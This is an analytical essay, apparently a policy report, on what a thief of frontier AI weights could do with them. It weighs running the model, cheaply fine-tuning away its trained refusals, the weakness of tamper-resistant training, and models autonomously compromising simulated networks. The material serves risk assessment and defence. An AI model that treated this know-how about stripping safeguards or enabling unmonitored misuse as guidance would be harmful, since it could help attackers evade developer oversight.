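The first two large models to leak, in 2023 and 2024, did little to test these obstacles. Meta was already giving LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", as Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris, and intended to publish it eventually. As Nevo understood it, one person who had the weights decided to post them. Anyone who downloaded that copy had a model that Meta had already prepared for outsiders to run. Nevo didn't regard the leak as a major security event, although people did learn from experimenting with the model, including about the weakness of its safeguards.

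RAND cites a January 2024 news report that Mistral's chief executive had confirmed the leak of the company's model. The headline described the model as approaching GPT-4's performance.

The leaks are poor evidence about how quickly a thief could run a closed model, because Meta had little to hide about how LLaMA worked and had already let many outsiders use it.

### How soon outsiders run a model they didn't build

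Open-weight releases are a better test because they are now so large and frequent. With each release, people who had no part in training the model receive the files and try to run it.

Kimi K3 is the most useful case. Moonshot announced it in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on July 27. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model in the three-trillion-parameter class and says its design breaks most of the assumptions built into existing software. Even so, the rival free programs vLLM and SGLang both supported it on the day of release. A single vLLM command would start it on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. About a day later, Hyperstack had copied the files to four servers and checked them. By then, Raschka had also published an independent description of the design in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

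The Hugging Face user with the 16 H200s also succeeded within days, on older chips than most of the official instructions assumed. vLLM failed on them because a bug made it load about 130 GB of weights onto each chip when 98 GB should have been enough. Doubling the number of chips barely helped. SGLang worked after the user fixed two problems with the network settings and temporary files. The model took 13 minutes to start from cold, and most of that time was spent loading the weights. The user posted the two working scripts and labeled them "generated", presumably meaning that an AI model wrote them.

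Before Kimi K3, vLLM had also offered same-day support for Kimi K2 in 2025 and for several of its successors, and it did so again for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers keep releasing large open-weight models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported a release in October, and Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) covered the December 4 announcement of an open-weight model with 2.74 trillion parameters.

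These cases make running a stolen model look easier than it would be, because the developers helped. Before releasing Kimi K3's weights, Moonshot explained the architecture to the vLLM team, wrote the first version of the code for it, and contributed a method for one of the hardest parts, reusing earlier computation when two requests begin with the same text. Nvidia and AMD wrote code for their own chips, and selected companies tested the result before the public had the weights. The vLLM team says same-day support usually depends on such early cooperation. The user with the H200s also benefited, since SGLang's developers had worked with Moonshot and already had settings for that chip.

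Same-day support is therefore similar to the IAEA's conversion times, which assume a builder who has prepared everything in advance. It shows how quickly outsiders can run a new model when they already have the right software. A thief who also stole the developer's code might be nearly as well prepared, but one with only the weights would have to do the work that Moonshot did for outside users before running the model.

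### What would slow a thief down

A thief with only the weights has to work out the architecture. The size and arrangement of the blocks of weights reveal a good deal of it. Anyone with Kimi K3's files could count its 93 layers and the 896 experts in each layer that uses them. But the block sizes alone wouldn't reveal that the model uses 16 of those experts for each token, or exactly which formula it applies between one block and the next. Kimi K3's formula is uncommon, and the vLLM team had to add support for it to their fast code for this kind of model.

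Nevo thought that the weights don't always reveal the whole architecture, but a thief doesn't have to deduce everything by inspection. A guess is easy to test by running the model. If the guess is badly wrong, the output will be gibberish, and the thief can try another. Small mistakes would cause more trouble, because the model might still write fluently while doing worse at difficult tasks, and the thief might not know how well it should have done. (For a model that the public can use, the thief could compare the stolen copy's answers with the developer's.)

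The architecture may not stay secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that the techniques behind AI models are much harder to contain than weights, because the knowledge is spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak in a conversation. An employee who steals the weights may already know the architecture.

A developer also prepares a model for the chips it uses, and the files may not suit the chips a thief can get. A mismatch can slow the model down. Kimi K3's weights, for example, are in a compressed four-bit format that Nvidia's newest chips can use directly and the H200 can't. According to the user who tried it, the model ran at 16.8 tokens a second because the weights had to be converted during use. vLLM got 111 tokens a second on eight of the newer chips, and 331 after adding a small helper model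 that guesses several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check. Somebody had to train that helper specifically for Kimi K3, and a thief would have to steal the equivalent for the stolen model, train one, or do without.

If the developer had designed the model for chips other than Nvidia's, the thief would need to rearrange the weights and perhaps rewrite parts of the software. But the weights' values don't depend on the chip, and the thief would have to convert them only once. Some non-Nvidia chips can also be rented, including Amazon's Trainium, which AWS lists alongside Nvidia's chips.

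The last difficulty is turning a model that answers questions into an agent, which can carry out a long task by itself. An agent needs software that gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line, carries out its tool requests, and returns the results. The model and this software must use exactly the same format. Even with Moonshot's help, vLLM sometimes couldn't read the format of Kimi K3's tool requests, so the requests were lost. Users also have to send back the model's earlier reasoning and tool requests at each turn, along with its visible answers. A thief who didn't know such rules might mistake a capable agent for a mediocre one.

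Outsiders do run open-weight models themselves. MindStudio describes Kimi K3 building the visible part of a web application in about four hours on linked Mac desktops that cost about $16,000 each. A cloud service using closed models did the same job in about 15 minutes, though some of the difference may come from the models and tools rather than the hardware. A closed developer's own agent software may be better than anything public, and a thief without it would lose some of the model's ability on long tasks. The loss would be smaller on tasks that are mostly questions and answers.

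None of these obstacles seems likely to stop a competent team. Engineers with experience of large open-weight models would probably need days if they also had the developer's code, and weeks or perhaps a few months if they had only the weights of an unfamiliar design. Much of the work on Kimi K3 went into speed, which a thief could postpone. This guess could be wrong for a model whose design differs greatly from anything public, because nobody has reported trying to run such a model without help.

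The thief can also prepare more fully before the theft than a bomb builder, who can practice only on substitute materials. A team planning to steal weights can rent the servers and run a real model with more than two trillion parameters, which is close to what it will do with the stolen one. If it prepared well, it might then only have to work out the architecture and convert the files.

### One copy or a fleet

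A copy of the weights loaded on one or two servers can handle many requests at once. The user with 16 H200s ran 54 at once, and total output was still rising at that point. One installation could therefore run a few dozen agents in parallel, each producing two or three tokens a second. Eight H200s use at most 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two or three electric kettles, though the rest of the server and its cooling add to that.

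Serving many users or agents would take far more hardware. To run 10,000 requests at once at the speeds this user measured, a thief would need 186 such installations, or nearly 3,000 chips, at a cost of about $426,000 a day. The chips alone would draw around two megawatts. Better software and newer hardware would greatly reduce these figures, but the thief would still need a data center and people to run it.

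Running the model efficiently also requires chips with very fast connections between them. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on linked groups of 64 or more chips, eight times the minimum number needed with the newest chips. AWS listed a 72-chip machine of this kind at $761.90 an hour, or about $18,300 a day. A thief who ran many small installations would avoid that cost but get less output from each chip.

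Even with enough money, chips are hard to get at this scale. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described renting a whole cluster as like "trying to buy drugs". The shortage favors large, established customers. A newcomer looking for thousands of chips would probably also attract questions, while an order for one or two servers is routine, even where export controls or a cloud company's customer checks apply.

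A thief who planned to sell access to a stolen model would therefore compete badly against a developer with its own data centers. Anyone who wanted to replace a large workforce with the model or run thousands of agents at once would also struggle, unless they already had a lot of computing power. The need for many servers is a barrier to these uses even after the theft, but it doesn't protect against a thief who needs only a few dozen agents, or one person asking questions, because one or two rented servers are enough for that.

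## What does it take to remove a stolen model's safeguards?

A thief who runs a stolen model on rented servers has already escaped some of its safeguards, because they were never in the stolen files. Other safeguards are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. Removing these from a large model costs about $1,200 or less, according to recent figures. Adding dangerous knowledge that the model never learned is harder, but developers can't prevent every dangerous ability by keeping such knowledge out of the model.

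### Safeguards in the weights and around them

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has safeguards both outside the model and trained into it. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) mentions systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. A downloaded copy includes only the trained refusals, and the same would be true of a stolen one.

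Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. The developer can also monitor the model's internal computations and written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that the developer can repair a closed model's safeguards as people find weaknesses in them. The developer loses all of these abilities over any copy that leaves its control.

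A stolen closed model might have even fewer safeguards than a published one. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could come "without any of the mitigations" found in open-weight models. A company that plans to publish its weights has a reason to build protection into them and to test what a hostile user could do with them, while one that expects to keep its weights private may rely more on filters and monitoring.

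Developers also keep versions of their models that refuse less. OpenAI uses "helpful-only" versions, which comply with nearly everything, to test what its models can do. Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's Mythos as a version of its Claude Fable 5 model that has the cybersecurity safeguards removed and is available only to vetted organizations. A thief who took Mythos's weights would not have to remove those safeguards if they were trained refusals. If they were filters, they would be separate from the weights, and the thief would avoid them by taking either model.

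### The cost of removing refusals

Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals for a tiny fraction of the model's training cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that in 2023 Lermen and colleagues removed them from Llama 2-Chat 70B, then one of Meta's larger open-weight models, for under $200 of computing.

The cost of removing safeguards has grown much more slowly than the size of the models. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5 in which the researchers needed less than $500 of computing. Kimi K2.5 has about 14 times as many parameters as the Llama model, but the reported upper limit on the cost is only two and a half times as high.

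The highest recent figure for removing a model's safeguards is about $1,200, for GLM-5.3. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports it in an account of a study by Anthropic. That is roughly a day's rent for one server with eight H200s, and less than 0.001% of the cost of developing a leading system. These figures don't include wages.

Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that a rival's open model is unsafe, but its result agrees with those of groups that don't compete with Z.ai. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers tested 21 leading open-weight models and could tamper with every one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it fairly resistant to manipulation through prompts compared with other Chinese open-weight models.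 It added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist such prompts.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that the problem isn't specific to open weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through a paid service, and researchers once weakened the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that way for less than 20 cents. So a criminal doesn't always need to steal weights to get a model that complies. But a company that runs such a service can check the customer's training data, watch how the customer uses the result and close the account, and it can do none of this to someone who has stolen the weights.

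Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. This matters for a model that anyone can download, but a thief who has broken into a leading developer and got its model running presumably has the skill or can hire someone who does. Removing the safeguards once is also enough, because the altered weights are as easy to copy as the originals. A bomb builder, by contrast, needs more fissile material and more metalwork for each new bomb.

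### OpenAI's test on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public study of what a hostile owner could do with a model. The researchers carried it out at OpenAI before the company released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

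This attacker is much stronger than one who only wants to stop a model from refusing requests. Wallace and colleagues gave the model two kinds of further training. One made it comply with unsafe requests, and the other was meant to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

After the hostile training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests. The released model had scored zero on one set of long written questions about creating biological threats because it wouldn't answer. The retrained model did better than the human experts on those questions, but it remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

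The team compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both areas. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from the biosecurity group SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

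The training did little to improve the model's hacking. Its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and none of the models got through any of five simulated computer networks without hints. OpenAI published the weights after its safety advisory group concluded that even the altered versions didn't reach "High" in either area, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

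In the study, gpt-oss lost its refusals, so the results are reassuring about gpt-oss only because it wasn't very dangerous to begin with. A thief would presumably choose a more capable model, and the comparison with o3 doesn't show what the stolen model could do once it stopped refusing.

GLM-5.3 is a more worrying case. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that the model can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Vonk describes a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into full attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release, succeeded in 56.

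### Does removing refusals make a model worse?

Wallace and colleagues found that removing a model's refusals need not cause damage that would limit how a thief could misuse it. With a little adjustment, their method kept the model's scores on general tests, including a set of difficult science questions. They attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to web browsing, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability.

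*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's underlying abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. If refusal training works this way, it makes sense that a thief can remove it cheaply and still have a capable model.

A careless thief might damage the model while removing its safeguards, since OpenAI's team had to adjust its method. But the thief could run public tests on the model before and after, and start again from an untouched copy if the scores fell.

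### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers could respond by making weights that are harder to alter. In tamper-resistant training, they train a finished model to lose a dangerous ability in a way meant to survive later fine-tuning. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material and is designed to leave the rest intact. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out unwanted behavior, then trains the model to avoid that behavior.

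So far these methods have delayed the removal of safeguards only briefly. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undid existing methods. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. In their own experiments, circuit breaking soon failed even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, so a user could remove the protection by accident. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that removing such safeguards takes minutes.

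### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK institute, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter searched the data for terms linked to biological threats. In some versions, a small AI model then checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version discarded 8 to 9 percent of the documents.

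The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of biology knowledge related to such threats, and their other abilities didn't suffer. The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much hostile training as models with the older protections had withstood.

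O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. One of these attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $200 at AWS's August price, so an attacker could afford to continue for longer. The researchers think good data would be harder to get than computing power. Their attack used an existing collection of about 24,000 biology documents, whose creators had spent over $200,000 on it and the related tests. A thief who wanted truly dangerous material might have to pay experts to assemble it. Getting that data is a much more serious obstacle than trained refusals, though nobody has measured how much more serious.

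Even without fine-tuning, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers included it in the question. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defense withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a novice with a pile of technical papers, because a capable model could explain them.

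OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It had filtered gpt-oss's training data for dangerous biology and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same reduction, but it did about as well. The reduction may have been too small, since O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove almost everything on their subject. Wallace and colleagues thought the result might mean that an attacker would gain little from putting the missing text back.

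The strongest evidence for filtering therefore comes from small models and multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab, which had just published two open-weight models, called filtering "an active research question rather than an established solution" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

### Why filtering won't work for programming

Filtering is most promising for knowledge that is precise and appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such knowledge with general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, which don't depend on exact facts. Other researchers had filtered abusive and harmful text out of training data, and some of their models were easier to manipulate afterwards.

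O'Brien and colleagues didn't test programming, but their reasoning suggests that filtering training data would do little to stop a model from hacking. Finding and exploiting software flaws draws on general programming skill, which models learn from a huge amount of ordinary code and which is one of the main things customers pay for. Developers could remove documents about attacks, but defenders need the same knowledge. In its rules for the Fable models, Anthropic says that writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, is part of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic considers the context when deciding whether to allow it. Filtering can't take that context into account because it happens before anyone makes a request.

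Wallace and colleagues found that most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. A developer that fixes these weaknesses for ordinary programming work will probably also make the model better at hacking, regardless of what it filtered out of the training data.

Filtering training data could still make the theft of a closed model less dangerous in biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without sensitive knowledge and let trusted users connect it to a separate database. Someone who stole only the weights wouldn't get the database. Everyone else would have a model somewhat less useful for medicine and research, and a company that already relies on filters around the model may not think filtering the data is worthwhile.

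### When there is nothing to remove

Sometimes the model doesn't refuse what the thief wants. The original gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests, which is one reason the hostile training improved its scores so little. The closed o3 refused in only 0.7 percent of cases. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations "without pushback" before its weights were public.

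Current closed models may be stricter. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, but the same techniques never worked on safeguarded Claude models. A thief wouldn't face whatever protection came from Claude's filters. A government that stole a model for ordinary software development or scientific research would have no reason to remove the refusals.

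## What still stands between a running model and serious harm?

A thief who has a stolen model running, with its refusals removed, still has to use its output to cause harm. One objection to the comparison is therefore that the weights thief also faces hard work, but after getting the model running, whereas the uranium thief faces it before having a weapon.

The strength of the objection depends on what the thief wants to do. In a cyberattack, the model can do much of the remaining work itself, sometimes within hours. A biological weapon still takes skilled laboratory work, and a large trial found no clear sign that AI models from 2025 helped beginners complete it. A rival state that wants the model for research or military work needs many copies of it, as well as staff and time.

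The quickest ways to misuse a stolen model are usually also the least destructive. Hacking one company does far less harm than a nuclear explosion, though an engineered disease could do more. The objection that obstacles remain once the model is running is weakest for cyberattacks, but only an exceptional cyberattack, or a great many ordinary ones, would do harm on a nuclear scale.

### Cyberattacks

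The most relevant test appears in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The UK institute had OpenAI's models attack Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company, without human help. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both compromised it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but its medians were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

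AISI built a weak route into its earlier simulated networks for the models to find. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in earlier tests.

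The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding.

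With the safeguards turned off, the test is a good guide to what a thief could do with a copy that lacks them, but not to what OpenAI's customers can do.

The setup error matters more because getting a foothold in a network is a separate task, though it may not be a hard one. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI plans separate tests of breaking into a network and moving around inside it.

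The biggest reason for caution about AISI's result is that the test had no security team, so it doesn't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models had no internet access during the test, whereas a thief's copy would have it.

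Results were more mixed on challenges based on real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement in one generation, but the model still failed more than 60 percent of them.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of cyber danger. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. AISI's test supports the rating on the second criterion. It is much weaker evidence about critical systems such as those that run a power grid, because Zero Energy imitates the office network of a commercial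 research company.

Attackers' actual use of AI has so far been less impressive. In a post of November 24, the NCSC said that AI-driven attacks had increased since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine hacking software, originally written for testing defenses, with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. They work faster and more thoroughly than people without these tools. But the NCSC had seen them exploit no new kinds of weakness, and it said that good security practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. The software is also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

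A week after that post, AISI reported that models had compromised Zero Energy in every completed run, even though its designers had followed many standard defensive practices. The two findings are compatible because the NCSC was describing attacks on organizations that had neglected the basics, by people using cheap or resold models, while AISI had the strongest models it had tested attack a carefully built network that nobody was monitoring. Good practice would therefore probably protect a company less against a thief with a stolen frontier model than it does against today's criminals, and more would depend on somebody noticing the attack in time. In its response to the test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

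Defenders may struggle to notice an attack in time. A company whose security staff work office hours could miss a five-hour attack entirely. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Software makers had been issuing fixes at a record rate since June, but these help only the customers who install them.

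A thief would run the model less efficiently than OpenAI does, but even if a typical run took ten times as long and cost ten times as much, it would still take less than a week and cost under $2,000. The thief would also have to choose a target and turn access to its network into money or damage. Stealing files or locking a company out of them is fairly straightforward once an attacker controls the network. Damaging industrial machinery may take specialist knowledge of the particular plant, and the test provides no evidence of how well a model would handle such a task.

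Building a weapon from stolen fissile material depends mainly on the thieves' own skill and organization, so a group that can't shape the metal can't build one. Once a stolen model is running, the success of a cyberattack depends mostly on the victim's defenses. A thief who fails against one company can try another, and a single installation on rented hardware can run dozens of agents at once.

### Biological weapons

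A model can advise someone making a biological weapon at every step, but that person still has to get the materials, do the laboratory work, produce enough of the agent and release it. The model's value to a thief therefore depends on how far good advice makes up for a lack of practical experience.

Advice helps a great deal with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet also had scores on four of the task sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting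 the best results the models could produce.

Results from a real laboratory were very different. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial of 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies' safety filters were turned off, so these participants' access was closer to a thief's than to an ordinary customer's.

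*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes how the organizers randomly assigned participants to an AI group or an internet group and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group. The difference, about four people versus five, could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

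This doesn't prove that the models were useless. So few people finished that the difference would have been statistically significant only if the AI group had more than twice as many finishers as the internet group. The AI group was ahead on 16 of 17 narrower measures. If those measures were independent, a lead that lopsided would come up by chance about once in 7,000 trials, but the same people's work counts towards all of them, so a few quick learners could produce much of the pattern. A modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

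The firmer finding is that the work is hard with or without AI. About 94 percent of the participants failed, even though they had a proper laboratory and did not have to work in secret. The median forecaster had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed, overestimating both the novices and the models.

The overestimate may be partly due to the models' high test scores. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organizers notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet the AI group's advantage in the laboratory was too small to detect. Even when a model can identify what went wrong, a beginner still has to describe the problem accurately and carry out the correction.

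The trial has two limits when applied to a theft. It used models from mid-2025, and a thief at the end of 2026 would steal a much more capable one. It also tested only novices, but a group able to break into a leading AI developer could probably recruit a trained biologist, or might work for a government that employs many. Someone who already has the manual skills may need only advice, which is what models are best at providing. Critics of the trial have made this point, and I don't think the results answer it, because no experts took part.

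Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory work, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Presumably they thought attacks would still be limited by the difficulty of getting the materials and avoiding the police, and by whether anyone wanted to start an epidemic in the first place.

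For biological weapons, then, the objection is largely right. Much like a bomb builder, the thief still has a long physical task to complete, and stealing the weights supplies none of the equipment or practice. But the thief can use the stolen model for advice on the remaining work, which plutonium can't provide.

### Use by a rival state

A government might steal a model to speed up scientific research, sort intelligence or plan military operations. The main obstacles are scale and organization. A major power has the data centers to run thousands of copies, but it would have to take the chips from other users, perhaps including its own AI companies.

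The government also needs people who can put the model to use. Intelligence work could start soonest, because an agency already holds the intercepted messages and documents it wants the model to read. A first version might take only a few weeks. Research takes longer because scientists have to check the model's ideas and try them out, and a new missile or radar still has to be built and tested. Military planners would also want to know when the model makes mistakes, and they would have to find out without help from the developer that trained it.

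A state that has stolen a model doesn't have to abandon this work for fear of the police, as a terrorist group might. The remaining work mostly just delays the state, as it would one that holds enriched uranium. The delay could be months for intelligence uses and years for weapons, though these are rough guesses. The state could also use the model for hacking while it started the slower projects.

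The delay makes the theft less valuable because the model becomes outdated. Nevo suggested in 2024 that stolen weights might put a thief years ahead, but that looks like an overestimate now that open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones.

### What does theft add when similar models are free?

Several companies publish the weights of very capable models, while plutonium has no comparable public source. A thief therefore gains only the capabilities that the stolen model has beyond the published ones, and only until a published model matches it.

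AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

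The free models were also cheaper to use. A long run on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Refusals were hardly a problem. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and AISI asked again. A free model is good enough for an ordinary criminal who wants to find careless companies, and breaking into OpenAI to steal a model would take more effort than it saved.

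However, a few months can make a big difference to harder attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, succeeded every time. That four-month gap is at the short end of AISI's range. Anyone who stole GPT-6.2 Astra's weights on release day would have had an ability that no free model was likely to match for some time.

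If open-weight models keep lagging by the same amount of time, one of them should match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking between about March and June 2027. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its measurements whether open models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine, which suggests that the lead doesn't last long, at least on that kind of task.

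AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A theft shortens or eliminates that time. This is the main harm that stolen weights add in cybersecurity, and it is largest just after a big advance.

The same lead matters less to someone whose remaining work is slow. A group that needs a year in the laboratory could begin with a free model and switch to a better one when it came out. A government planning a five-year weapons program would also lose little by waiting, especially if its own companies made the free models. But AISI measured only hacking and cautions against extending its results to other abilities. The lead could be larger in biology, and stealing the weights would then add more than one would infer from these figures.

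Criminals can also buy access to closed models from the illegal resellers that the NCSC mentions. They then don't need to steal the weights or get the hardware to run them, but the developer may notice the misuse and close the account. A thief with stolen weights gets the newest abilities without that risk.

### The remaining obstacles beside weaponization

Someone who steals fissile material to make a nuclear explosion still has to build a weapon, while a weights thief with no fixed plan can choose whichever use requires the least further work. The table's time estimates for bombs apply to states and groups that already have enough material, and those for AI assume that the model is running without its refusals.

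| Use | What remains | What it depends on most | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb, built by a state | Weaponization | Trained people and earlier preparation | Weeks if fully prepared, otherwise months to a year or more |
| Nuclear bomb, built by a terrorist group | Weaponization and delivery | Skill with the material, recruitment and secrecy | Possibly years, and most groups would probably fail |
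| Cyberattack | Get a foothold, avoid detection, turn access into damage | The victim's security | Hours or days for an unwatched network, unknown for a well-defended one |
| Biological weapon | Get materials, do the laboratory work, release the result | Practical skill, which a trained biologist may already have | Unknown, but few novices finished even the trial's tasks in eight weeks |
| State research, intelligence or military work | Run many copies, fit them into existing work, test the results | Computing power and staff | Perhaps weeks for some intelligence work, months or years for the rest |

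## How much does a missing step after the theft raise the expected damage?

If a thief gets through some step with probability p, removing that step multiplies the expected damage by 1/p. The effect of removing weaponization therefore depends on how often a thief with fissile material would manage to build a bomb. With one well-known set of values, the expected damage is multiplied by 2.5. With the most skeptical values, it rises more than a thousandfold, though from a tiny starting point. If the thief is an advanced state, it hardly rises at all.

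All of these figures compare a real nuclear theft with a hypothetical one in which the material needs no work to become a weapon. They show how much protection the need to build a weapon provides. Using them to estimate the damage from stolen weights requires further assumptions, several of which are hard to defend.

### Bunn's model

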